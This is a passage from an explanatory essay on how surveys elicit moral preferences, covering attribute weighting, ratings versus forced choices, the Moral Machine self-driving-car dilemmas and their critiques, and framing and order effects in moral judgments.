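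Experimenters have shown people the same attributes with wider or narrower ranges to test whether they adjust their ratings as they should. The usual measure is an index that equals 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs between attributes.

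Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little for range with both methods tested. Monat puts their average index at 0.34. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare bare criteria in pairs, has the same problem. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, its weights responded significantly less to range than weights from trade-offs did. Asking people to compare values in pairs is therefore not enough if they don't know how much of each value is at stake.

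People who ignore the stated range when rating importance may have a sensible reason. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their rating when the set of options changes a little. Monat describes six later experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this account. Five showed no sensitivity to range. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not connect to anything they knew, so they could rely only on the stated range. A rating of 7 for years of life may therefore be sensible, but the designer cannot use it as a weight without knowing which range the respondent imagined.

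### Swing weighting

The standard fix is to ask people how much the difference between an attribute's worst and best levels matters, instead of asking about the attribute by name. The British civil service teaches this method, called swing weighting, in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). The guide calls weighting by name alone "not a valid approach". Its example is safety, which people may weight very heavily because it sounds important, even if the options barely differ in safety.

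For the kidney case, the procedure starts with an imaginary patient who would gain 5 years and has no children, the worst level of each attribute. The respondent says which single improvement would strengthen the patient's claim most. If it is the swing from 5 to 25 years, that swing scores 100. The respondent then scores the swing from no children to two in proportion, here at 67. The analyst rescales the scores to add up to 1, which gives the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the left-hand column of the table. With the narrow range, the same respondent should give the children 100 and the years only 15. Dividing each weight by its range gives the value of one year and of one child, and their ratio is about 6.7 years per child with either range.

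Real respondents do not adjust this well. The index for swing weights in Fischer's experiments was 0.62, which is far better than 0.12 but can still lead to the wrong decision. Monat gives the example of a car buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins easily, although the most expensive is better in every other respect and costs only $200 more. Full adjustment for the small price range would cut the weight of price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win. An index of 0.62 cuts the weight only to about 0.51, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 points to 4.94.

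Monat concludes that analysts should change the scale instead of trying to correct people's weights. Respondents would say what they regard as a terrible price and an excellent one, and analysts would score every option between those limits, so that a $200 difference stays small. People seem to have such ranges in mind already, so this is a reasonable proposal for prices or years of life. It would need testing with moral attributes, because a respondent may never have thought about what counts as a long wait for a kidney.

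Both repairs also require attributes that have levels, as "years gained" does. "Privacy" and "dignity" have none, so someone has to describe, for example, the worst and best treatment of people's data. Once the survey includes those descriptions, respondents are judging a pair of cases. Neither repair helps when the weight of one attribute depends on the level of another. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to take it seriously when a person will not state a preference because "it depends". Its guide is written for facilitated workshops, where someone can ask what it depends on, whereas an online questionnaire will usually just record a number.

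### Both formats, same people

A more direct test is to collect ratings and choices from the same respondents. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, did this with 132 university students in Australia. The students watched videos of teaching software, some of which tracked students' gaze or read their facial expressions and then offered a hint or called a teacher. They rated 18 concerns, three for each of six principles, from 1 to 5. They then saw six broader statements, one per principle, in all 15 possible pairs and picked the more worrying statement from each pair.

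The two formats largely agreed. Privacy had an average rating of 4.14 and autonomy 4.10, while fairness came last with 2.73. In the paired choices autonomy won 515 times and privacy 462 times, out of a possible 660 each. The other four principles won between 240 and 269 times, with fairness again last. (The published wins add up to 1,995, although there were only 1,980 choices, so at least one count must be slightly off.)

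The choices showed more clearly how much the values differed in importance. The ratings did not distinguish autonomy from privacy, but the Bradley-Terry model of the choices gave autonomy a strength of 0.39, privacy 0.27 and fairness 0.08. These strengths imply that a student would pick autonomy over privacy about 59% of the time and over fairness about 83% of the time.

The agreement is weaker evidence for questionnaires than it looks. All the students rated the concerns before choosing between them, so some may have tried to make their choices consistent with their ratings. The statements also differed between the tasks. One of the privacy ratings concerned "sharing information about my emotional states with others", while the paired statement was about students not controlling their private information. The choices were between abstract concerns, so neither task required a student to accept,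 say, less privacy in return for better teaching. Han and colleagues suggest that fairness may have scored low because students know little about biased algorithms. If so, the same lack of knowledge affected both the ratings and the choices.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) compared importance ratings with choices between whole cases. Participants in its kidney study chose between pairs of patients in up to five sessions. Those who completed all five then scored how much each of eight patient features had influenced their decisions, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in models fitted to the same people's choices.

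Participants who had answered repeated questions most consistently showed the largest gap between their self-reported scores and their choices. They appeared to use very few features when choosing, but named more as relevant. They may have overstated how much they had considered. Alternatively, they may have decided on years of life whenever patients differed much in it, and considered dependents only when they did not. The model would then give dependents little weight, although participants were right to call them relevant. The difference between groups was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and there was no significant difference for the rankings or written descriptions. Ranking stops people from giving every feature a high score, but similar gaps in every group do not show that the ranks were accurate.

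Outside moral questions, people can be very good at reporting how they weigh different attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Decision scientists asked to predict the results had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

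Farber (2026) found nearly the opposite for food. Only 12.9% of 471 participants had the same top priority in their explicit ranking as in their choices. But part of the mismatch may come from estimation error, because participants each made just 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, which is little data for estimating one person's weights.

The high correlations for homes suggest that people can report what matters to them, but they do not show that the usual questionnaire works. Morris's participants and the kidney participants described choices they had just made, after seeing how much the options differed, whereas most questionnaires are given to people who have seen no cases. A fairer test would collect ratings on a separate day, before participants see any cases, and check how well the ratings predict choices that researchers did not use to fit their model.

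### Trading one principle against another

A choice experiment can also use abstract values as its attributes. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 11 principles from a review of 84 AI ethics guidelines and tested them with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined one setting: medical diagnosis and treatment, an application for a bank loan, or a course taught by AI. They then made 11 choices, each between two AI systems with four randomly picked principles apiece. Three short phrases explained each principle, such as "User data is secure & protected" for privacy.

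Respondents had to trade some principles off against others, but they never saw how a system had affected anyone. Overall, privacy had the largest weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Sustainability (0.02) was indistinguishable from solidarity, which the researchers set at zero as the baseline. These preferences are mild, since by the logit formula, replacing solidarity with privacy in one of two otherwise equal systems raises that system's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%.

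The ranking of the principles changed with the setting. Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) gained weight in the medical setting and lost it in the financial one, where justice and fairness came first. Carroll and colleagues take this as evidence that people's ethical priorities depend on context, but the range problem could equally explain it. Each principle was either listed or not, so participants had to imagine what a system without it would be like. Medical software that didn't avoid harm might kill someone, whereas the harm from an AI tutor might be a wasted term. Someone who cares equally about harm in both settings should therefore give avoiding it more weight in the medical one.

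Results for the same principle also differ between studies. Among the Australian students, autonomy came first and fairness last, but in the four-country experiment fairness came second and autonomy ninth of 11. The students had just watched software monitor a learner's face, and their autonomy statement was about having no choice over its use. Carroll and colleagues' description of autonomy began with freedom of expression. A designer who concluded from either study that "people value autonomy" would be relying on a term that meant different things in each.

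When the researchers sorted participants by their pattern of choices, 47% fell into a class that seemed to have almost no preferences. Its weights were close to zero for every principle except responsibility, which had a weight of only 0.10. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they are content to leave ethics to regulators. But a choice model also produces near-zero weights for people who click at random, find the phrases too vague to compare, or are torn between principles. The only attention check came at the start of the survey. Importance ratings could have helped separate these explanations, because someone who rates all 11 principles as extremely important is not indifferent to them.

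Comparisons between countries are ambiguous in the same way. Chinese participants gave privacy a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.37 among Australians, but their weights were lower for most principles and they were more likely to be in the disengaged class. They may care less about privacy, or they may have answered less consistently, which shrinks all the weights together. They were also recruited through a different platform. The order of the weights within China is more reliable evidence, with justice and fairness first and transparency second.

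### Where questionnaires do better

Psychologists have worked especially hard to make questionnaires good for comparing groups. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes a revised 36-item MFQ that researchers tested on 3,902 people in 19 nations. Answers to the items for each foundation were consistent with one another in every country, with reliability coefficients between 0.73 and 0.95, and the questionnaire's structure was similar across populations. In the United States, *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reported four studies in which liberals favoured care and fairness over the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more equally. A team that collects choices about kidneys could use such a questionnaire to check whether its volunteers resemble the wider public.

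Ratings also cover more concerns with the same number of answers. Students in Han and colleagues' study rated 18 concerns with 18 answers, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 153. The ratings showed that students worried more about what would happen to their data than about how the algorithm worked, though both concerns came under transparency. The paired task could not have shown this difference because it used only six broad statements.

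A Dutch evaluation of the 20-item MFQ, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, advised researchers to stop using the questionnaire because four items are too few to measure a foundation reliably. Surveys that ask for a single rating of each AI principle collect even less data on each one.

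## Forced choices about self-driving cars, and what a third answer changes

Importance ratings let people avoid choosing between values. A forced choice has the opposite problem, because people have to rank two groups even if they think nobody should. Researchers have argued about this problem most in the case of the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail.

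### Thirteen crashes at a time

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In every dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another. Visitors saw a picture of each outcome and clicked on the one they preferred.

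*SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models imitate survey respondents, reproduces one of these questions. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Someone who chooses to swerve may want to save children or to protect pedestrians.

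Awad and colleagues separated such motives by varying nine attributes. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, two concerned each of the characters' age, gender, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number, and one was entirely random. In every dilemma, chance also decided the other three attributes: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These even out over millions of answers, so children are passengers about as often as elderly people are. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether visitors would have repeated their answers.

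The researchers measured each attribute's influence by its average marginal component effect. This is the probability that visitors spared characters with one level of the attribute, minus the probability that they spared characters with the other level, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age it was 0.49, so when visitors had to choose between a young group and an old one, they saved the young about 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%.

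Unlike the logit weights described earlier, this calculation doesn't assume that people add up weighted attributes, but it does average over people. An effect of 0.49 could mean that nearly everyone leans towards the young, or that half the visitors always save the young while the other half ignore age and save them 50% of the time by chance, which gives an average effect of 0.50. So the figure alone can't rule out that half the visitors want cars to ignore age.

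### Whom visitors saved, and who they were

Visitors' three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also tended to save women, fit people, people of higher status and people who were crossing legally. They had slight preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall cited the preference for saving dogs over criminals as an example of an unethical choice.

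The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Across the whole sample, respondents' own age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. Men and women both tended to save women, for example, though women did so more.

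Visitors chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. About 586,000 of them answered questions about themselves, and only 27% of these were women. Most were men in their twenties or thirties with a college education. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the national population, only the second-smallest effect (passengers against pedestrians) changed direction or rank. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for other ways in which people who enjoy a viral website about car crashes may differ from the public. Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

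The results conflicted with the only official rules for such cases at the time, in which a German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age in 2017. Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments must follow the public, but they predicted a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already gone further, using about 18 million of the comparisons to build a voting model that could make such decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that using the data to automate decisions turns a description of what people prefer into a standard of what is moral. Both the prediction and the voting model depend on the assumption that people who save a child when they have only two answers also want a rule that puts children first.

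### "Treat equally"

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this assumption with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked what policy cars should follow on one attribute at a time, for example whether to kill men to save women or kill women to save men. About half the participants, chosen at random, had only these two answers. The others had a third, to treat the lives of men and women equally.

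When participants had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women. When a second group could also choose equality, 97.9% did, so at most 2.1% can have chosen to save women. These were different people, so the figures don't show anyone changing their mind. But the groups differed only in the answers they were offered, so almost all of the 87.7% must have been people who would have chosen equality if they could. They may have relied on a slight preference for saving women, or a convention they knew, because they had no other basis for choosing.

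Equality was the most common answer for seven of the eight attributes in the survey. The exception was the number of lives.

Bigman and Gray saw that "treat equally" might appeal to people only because it does not mention killing. So in a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

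In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One made decisions based on features of the situation, such as how many people would die. The other also considered personal features, such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This question is closer to a real decision about regulation, but it is still a forced choice between packages. Someone who wanted cars to save children, but was appalled by the idea of saving executives before homeless people, had to accept both rules or reject both. The result is therefore good evidence that people oppose the whole package, but weak evidence about their views on age.

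### Dropping the word "kill"

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the way a question is asked can affect the answers. They objected that the third answer in the first study had an unfair advantage because, unlike the other two, it didn't contain the word "kill". They argued that this option could just as accurately have been worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also noted that the second study's wording, which falls somewhere between these two wordings, lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. For age, the share fell from 77.3% to 61.1%.

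Some of that drop may come from who answered rather than from the wording, because the first study used samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, while the second, three months later, used American workers from an online marketplace. Even after the drop, most people wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness, status and age.

Awad and colleagues also defended the two-answer design by arguing that a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it too and decided by the other attributes. If millions had done so, they argued, the age effect would have disappeared. This is true if nearly everyone does it, but as the arithmetic above shows, half the visitors could have done it and left an effect of about 0.5. Visitors also had to think of this strategy themselves, since the site only asked what the car should do. One clear advantage of the design is that it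 measures how attributes compare when they conflict. Bigman and Gray's questions each cover one attribute, so they cannot show whether someone would save two elderly people or one child.

### Where the sliders started

The reply also contained new data. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions reached a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute, with no mention of killing in the answers. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant treating them equally.

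Awad and colleagues reported the final positions for 585,531 users. Four strong preferences from the dilemmas remained: for saving humans, more lives, the young, and people crossing legally. The most common position was equality for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. The same was true for social status, although the same users had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had picked up an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

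The slider results on gender, fitness and status support Bigman and Gray. The main remaining disagreement is about age, where the sliders' starting positions could have affected the answers. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than at the midpoint. A user who had mostly saved the young would therefore have found the age slider already close to the baby. People tend to adjust too little from a starting value, and a user in a hurry could have left the slider where it was.

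More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 of them, about a third, moved the slider for one particular attribute. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This excludes users who left a slider alone, but still includes those who moved it too little. For example, someone who starts next to the baby and drags the slider halfway to the midpoint still appears to favour the young.

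There is also some doubt about what the sliders measured. According to the reply, users showed how important each attribute should be, but the 2018 paper says they used what appear to be the same sliders to report how important each attribute had been in their decisions. A user could truthfully report having saved the young while believing that a car should ignore age.

The sliders are good evidence that people reject a status rule. Users who had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas had to drag that slider away from its starting point to reach equality, and equality was still the most common choice. The evidence that people want an age rule is much weaker, as it is wherever the sliders agreed with the dilemmas, because users could agree by leaving the slider where it started. Starting a random half of the users at the midpoint would have shown how much the starting positions mattered.

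### Equal treatment by which rule?

A programmer who knows that 97.9% of people want men and women treated equally still does not know what the car should do when it must hit a man or a woman. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people really want impartiality in these cases. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if certain considerations do not influence it. Impartiality rules out deciding by gender, but the car still needs some other rule for deciding whom to hit.

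Several rules would work, and they have different consequences. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and it can only avoid her by hitting a man. Deciding at random gives each a 50% chance of dying, while never swerving means the woman dies. Never swerving is impartial, because her gender plays no part, but it doesn't give the two an equal chance. Some cases need a combination of rules. If a car will kill both a mother and her child unless it swerves into one of them, a sensible program would first rule out staying on course and then choose at random which of them to hit.

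Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which the car had to hit a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, or a child or an elderly person. The third answer was always an impartial rule: do nothing, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to do nothing, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. Bigman was an author of both this study and the earlier criticism, but the new wording largely meets Awad and colleagues' objection. The alternation answer, for instance, said that the car would be "killing the doctor" or "killing the homeless person". Even so, about 90% chose an impartial rule for gender and 74% for status. For age, only 41% did, and the rest preferred to save the child.

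The different methods can now be compared attribute by attribute.

| | Choices on the Moral Machine | Most common slider position | Ignore it (Bigman and Gray, reworded) | Impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | Equality | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Fitness | Favoured the fit | Equality | 88.8% | – |
| Status | Favoured higher status | Equality | 84.7% | 73.5% |
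| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Save the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| Lawfulness | Favoured the lawful | Save the lawful | At most 46.9% | – |

The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on gender and status is stronger evidence than any single percentage. The share of people who want age ignored ranges from 41% to 77% depending on how the researchers worded the third answer, so these results don't establish whether a majority wants age ignored.

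Number of lives was the exception in Bigman and Gray's survey, but it also looks less settled when the third answer is a coin toss. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, used money in place of lives. German students earned a small sum by doing a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one other student or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose at random. When the losses were hypothetical, 34.6% let the computer choose, compared with 46% when the losses were real. With about 50 deciders in each group, that difference could easily be chance. When the losses were real, 48% chose to have the single student lose the money. In both cases, a large minority accepted a 50% risk of the worse outcome rather than pick the victims themselves.

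The people who randomised could have been avoiding responsibility, so the researchers asked 72 other students to judge the decisions. Half rated the person who randomised as the most moral, while 45.8% chose the person who took one student's money to spare two.

### A representative sample, and a time limit

The Moral Machine's volunteers were unrepresentative, but a better sample does not supply the missing third answer. For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed a sample of 1,317 people that closely resembled Sweden's general population. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either go straight on, killing its passengers, or swerve, killing pedestrians on the other side of the road. Each respondent saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version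 in which the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, adults crossing against a red light, or ten-year-old children.

| | Adults crossing legally | Adults crossing on red | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to go straight on, killing the passengers | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Passengers given up to save one more pedestrian | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| Passengers at risk before the car should kill a lone pedestrian | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

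The second row contains trade-off rates from a logit model. In the first version, the average respondent valued one more pedestrian and one more passenger about equally. The third row is much higher because the model also includes a fixed bonus for going straight on, however many people are at risk. In the first version this bonus was worth about 3.3 passengers, and adding the 1.05 for the pedestrian gives 4.4.

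It isn't clear what the bonus represents. Swerving always killed pedestrians in this survey, so respondents may have disliked making the car act, or they may have thought that people who get into a car should bear its risks. The Moral Machine could separate the two, because it varied which group was in the car's path, and it found that both preferences were weak.

When one group was larger, about two thirds of the Swedish choices saved it, but only 20% of respondents saved the larger group every time they could. In the version with adults crossing legally, 53% of respondents went straight on in all ten choices. Most choices can therefore fit a rule that few people follow consistently. A designer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the population believed in saving the most lives, when only a minority held that position.

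Age and blame clearly affected respondents' choices, and Habla and colleagues conclude from this that Swedish preferences are largely at odds with the German commission. But respondents could not choose the commission's rule. Their only alternative to picking an option was to leave the question blank after a prompt to answer it, which they did for 355 of 13,170 choices (2.7%).

People choose a visible third option more often than they leave a question blank. In November 2021, researchers gave 406 paid online participants eight crash dilemmas with "no preference" as a third answer, which they chose in 18.9% of 3,158 answers. They chose it most often when there were as many pedestrians as passengers. In 62.5% of answers they wanted the car to swerve, which in this survey saved the pedestrians. Most choices favoured pedestrians in both surveys, although saving them meant staying on course in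 the Swedish survey and swerving in this one. This makes it harder to attribute the Swedish result to a dislike of swerving, though the surveys also differ in other ways.

Some participants had only 15 seconds per dilemma, about the average time people took in a trial run without a limit. Even this mild pressure made them more likely to choose to swerve. Habla and colleagues' respondents had no time limit, and neither did most visitors to the Moral Machine. Unhurried answers are the better guide if a rule is supposed to reflect considered judgment, but visitors to the Moral Machine were still free to answer quickly.

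### From a choice to a rule

Leaving a question blank, having no preference and wanting equal treatment are different answers, and the share of respondents who gave them in these surveys ranged from 3% to 98%. Someone who answers "no preference" may be unable to decide, which deserves separate study. "Treat equally" is a moral position that a forced choice hides. For this reason, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which put the crash dilemmas to chatbots, warns that the scenarios may lead researchers to overestimate some preferences.

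Forced choices work best for considerations that people already accept as relevant. If everyone agrees that the number of lives matters, a series of choices can show how much it matters compared with obeying the law, for example. But the choices cannot show whether a consideration should count at all. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If visitors had been made to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would infer that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

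People may also accept a rule in one role and reject it in another. Scientific American describes earlier studies of nearly 2,000 people, who thought a self-driving car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally but would have preferred to buy one that put the occupants first. Their reaction might differ again after a crash. Awad and colleagues expected outrage if a car sacrificed a child. But Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by De Freitas and Cikara (2021) in which people were outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, even a group they did not favour. A rule that sacrifices the elderly could therefore also provoke a backlash, including from people who had chosen to save the child.

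A designer who wants weights for a kidney program can avoid part of this problem by first asking people which attributes may count, with "ignore it" as a possible answer, and then asking them to trade off only the attributes that remain. Freedman and colleagues used a similar approach. Respondents who want to ignore everything about the patients would still have to choose between a lottery and a queue, because someone has to receive the kidney.

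## Experiments on wording, order and point of view

Researchers can keep the options the same and randomly vary their wording, the preceding question, or the position respondents imagine themselves in. If answers differ between versions that describe the same options in different words, psychologists call the difference a framing effect.

### Saved or dead

The standard example is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose result was certain. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first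 programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although both groups were offered the same two programmes.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each extra gain or loss matters less the further it is from that point. The word "saved" sets the starting point at 600 deaths. Rescuing 200 people then seems worth more than a third as much as rescuing 600, so the sure result looks better than the gamble. The word "die" sets the starting point at no deaths. Then 400 deaths seem more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better.

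Later studies have usually found a smaller effect. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 well-known psychology findings, including this one, in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, report that project's effect as a Cohen's d of 0.62, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the two groups. If answers to the two versions combined split evenly, roughly 64% of people would choose a given option in one version and 36% in the other, a gap of about 27 points, compared with 50 in the original study. Rachev and colleagues gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020 and found a larger effect than Klein's team had. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, used data from the same survey and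 found the effect in all 49 countries they examined.

Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, got a different result. In autumn 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans how their state should loosen its restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. The gap may have been small because people think harder about such a question during a real epidemic. But it was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, though this group was too small for a firm result. Most of the 11 other pandemic estimates that Gaines collected were at least as large as Klein and colleagues' estimate.

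### Beyond the disease problem

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a moral scenario worded in terms of gains with the same scenario worded in terms of losses. Where different people read the two versions, the average effect was 0.50, or about 61% against 39% on an evenly split question. But few small studies reported small effects, and many results lay just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 imaginary results to stand for the missing ones, the average fell to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%.

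Neither average is a good forecast for a survey about kidneys, because the disease problem and its close variants supplied 207 of the roughly 240 effects in the analysis. The original problem averaged 0.55, the variants 0.53, and everything except the original 0.46, so the few scenarios of other kinds must have averaged below 0.46. The corrected average also looks too low for the disease problem itself, since Klein and colleagues reported every sample regardless of result and still found 0.62.

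Some of those other scenarios are sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person saves several. McDonald and colleagues cite experiments by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in which more participants agreed to act when the options were described as saving people than when they were described as killing them. This supports Awad and colleagues' complaint that the word "kill" discouraged participants from choosing some of Bigman and Gray's answer options.

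A change of verb can also affect how strict a rule people seem to want. In Rugg's 1941 experiment, 62% of Americans said the country should not *allow* speeches against democracy, but only 46% of another group said it should *forbid* them. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment and found an even larger difference. A company may therefore end up with a stricter rule if it asks whether a chatbot should be "allowed" to write erotica than if it asks whether this should be "forbidden".

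### Renaming the same act

The answers in these surveys had no consequences for anyone. In *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019), 567 people played an extreme dictator game for real money. Each decided whether they or another participant, who had no say, would get 50 cents. Each person saw the two options described with one of six verbs. For example, some could "steal" or "not steal", while others could "give" or "not give", with the same two results.

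| Verb in the two options | Share who let the other person have the money |
|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% |
| Take | about 15% |
| Demand | about 15% |
| Donate | about 12% |
| Give | about 9% |
| Boost | 5.0% |

(The four middle figures follow from Capraro and Vanzo's regression coefficients.)

"Steal" made people significantly more generous than any other verb did. "Boost" made them less generous than "take" and "demand" did, but the differences among "take", "demand", "donate" and "give" could all be chance. With about 95 people per verb, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of a few points. Earlier experiments had compared giving with taking, and several found no difference either.

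Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people how right or wrong each action was. The further apart they rated the two options, the more often the first group had given the money away. This suggests the first group was responding to the moral judgment that the verb expressed. For survey designers, words that imply a moral judgment, such as "steal", are a greater risk than the choice between ordinary synonyms.

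### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of cases affects even professional philosophers' moral judgments. They found order effects of similar size in philosophers and in two comparison groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up with a harder test in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. In the Switch case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, by using a lever to drop a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

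Switch had an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. The rating for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. It seems that people who have just condemned pushing the hiker see diverting the boxcar as a similar act, while people who have just accepted the diversion still object to the push. As a result, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push did. The order of the scenarios would therefore affect a survey's findings on whether the public sees a moral difference between the two acts.

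Philosophers were no more resistant to order effects than the other academics, and they were just as sensitive to wording in problems about disease and similar nuclear accidents. In the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths and 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion were no more resistant. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that experts are subject to order effects.

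The evidence is weaker for effects on general principles. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the second study the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings of abstract principles may be less sensitive to order than judgments of cases, though the second study also put the disease problems between the trolley cases and the questions about principles.

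### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

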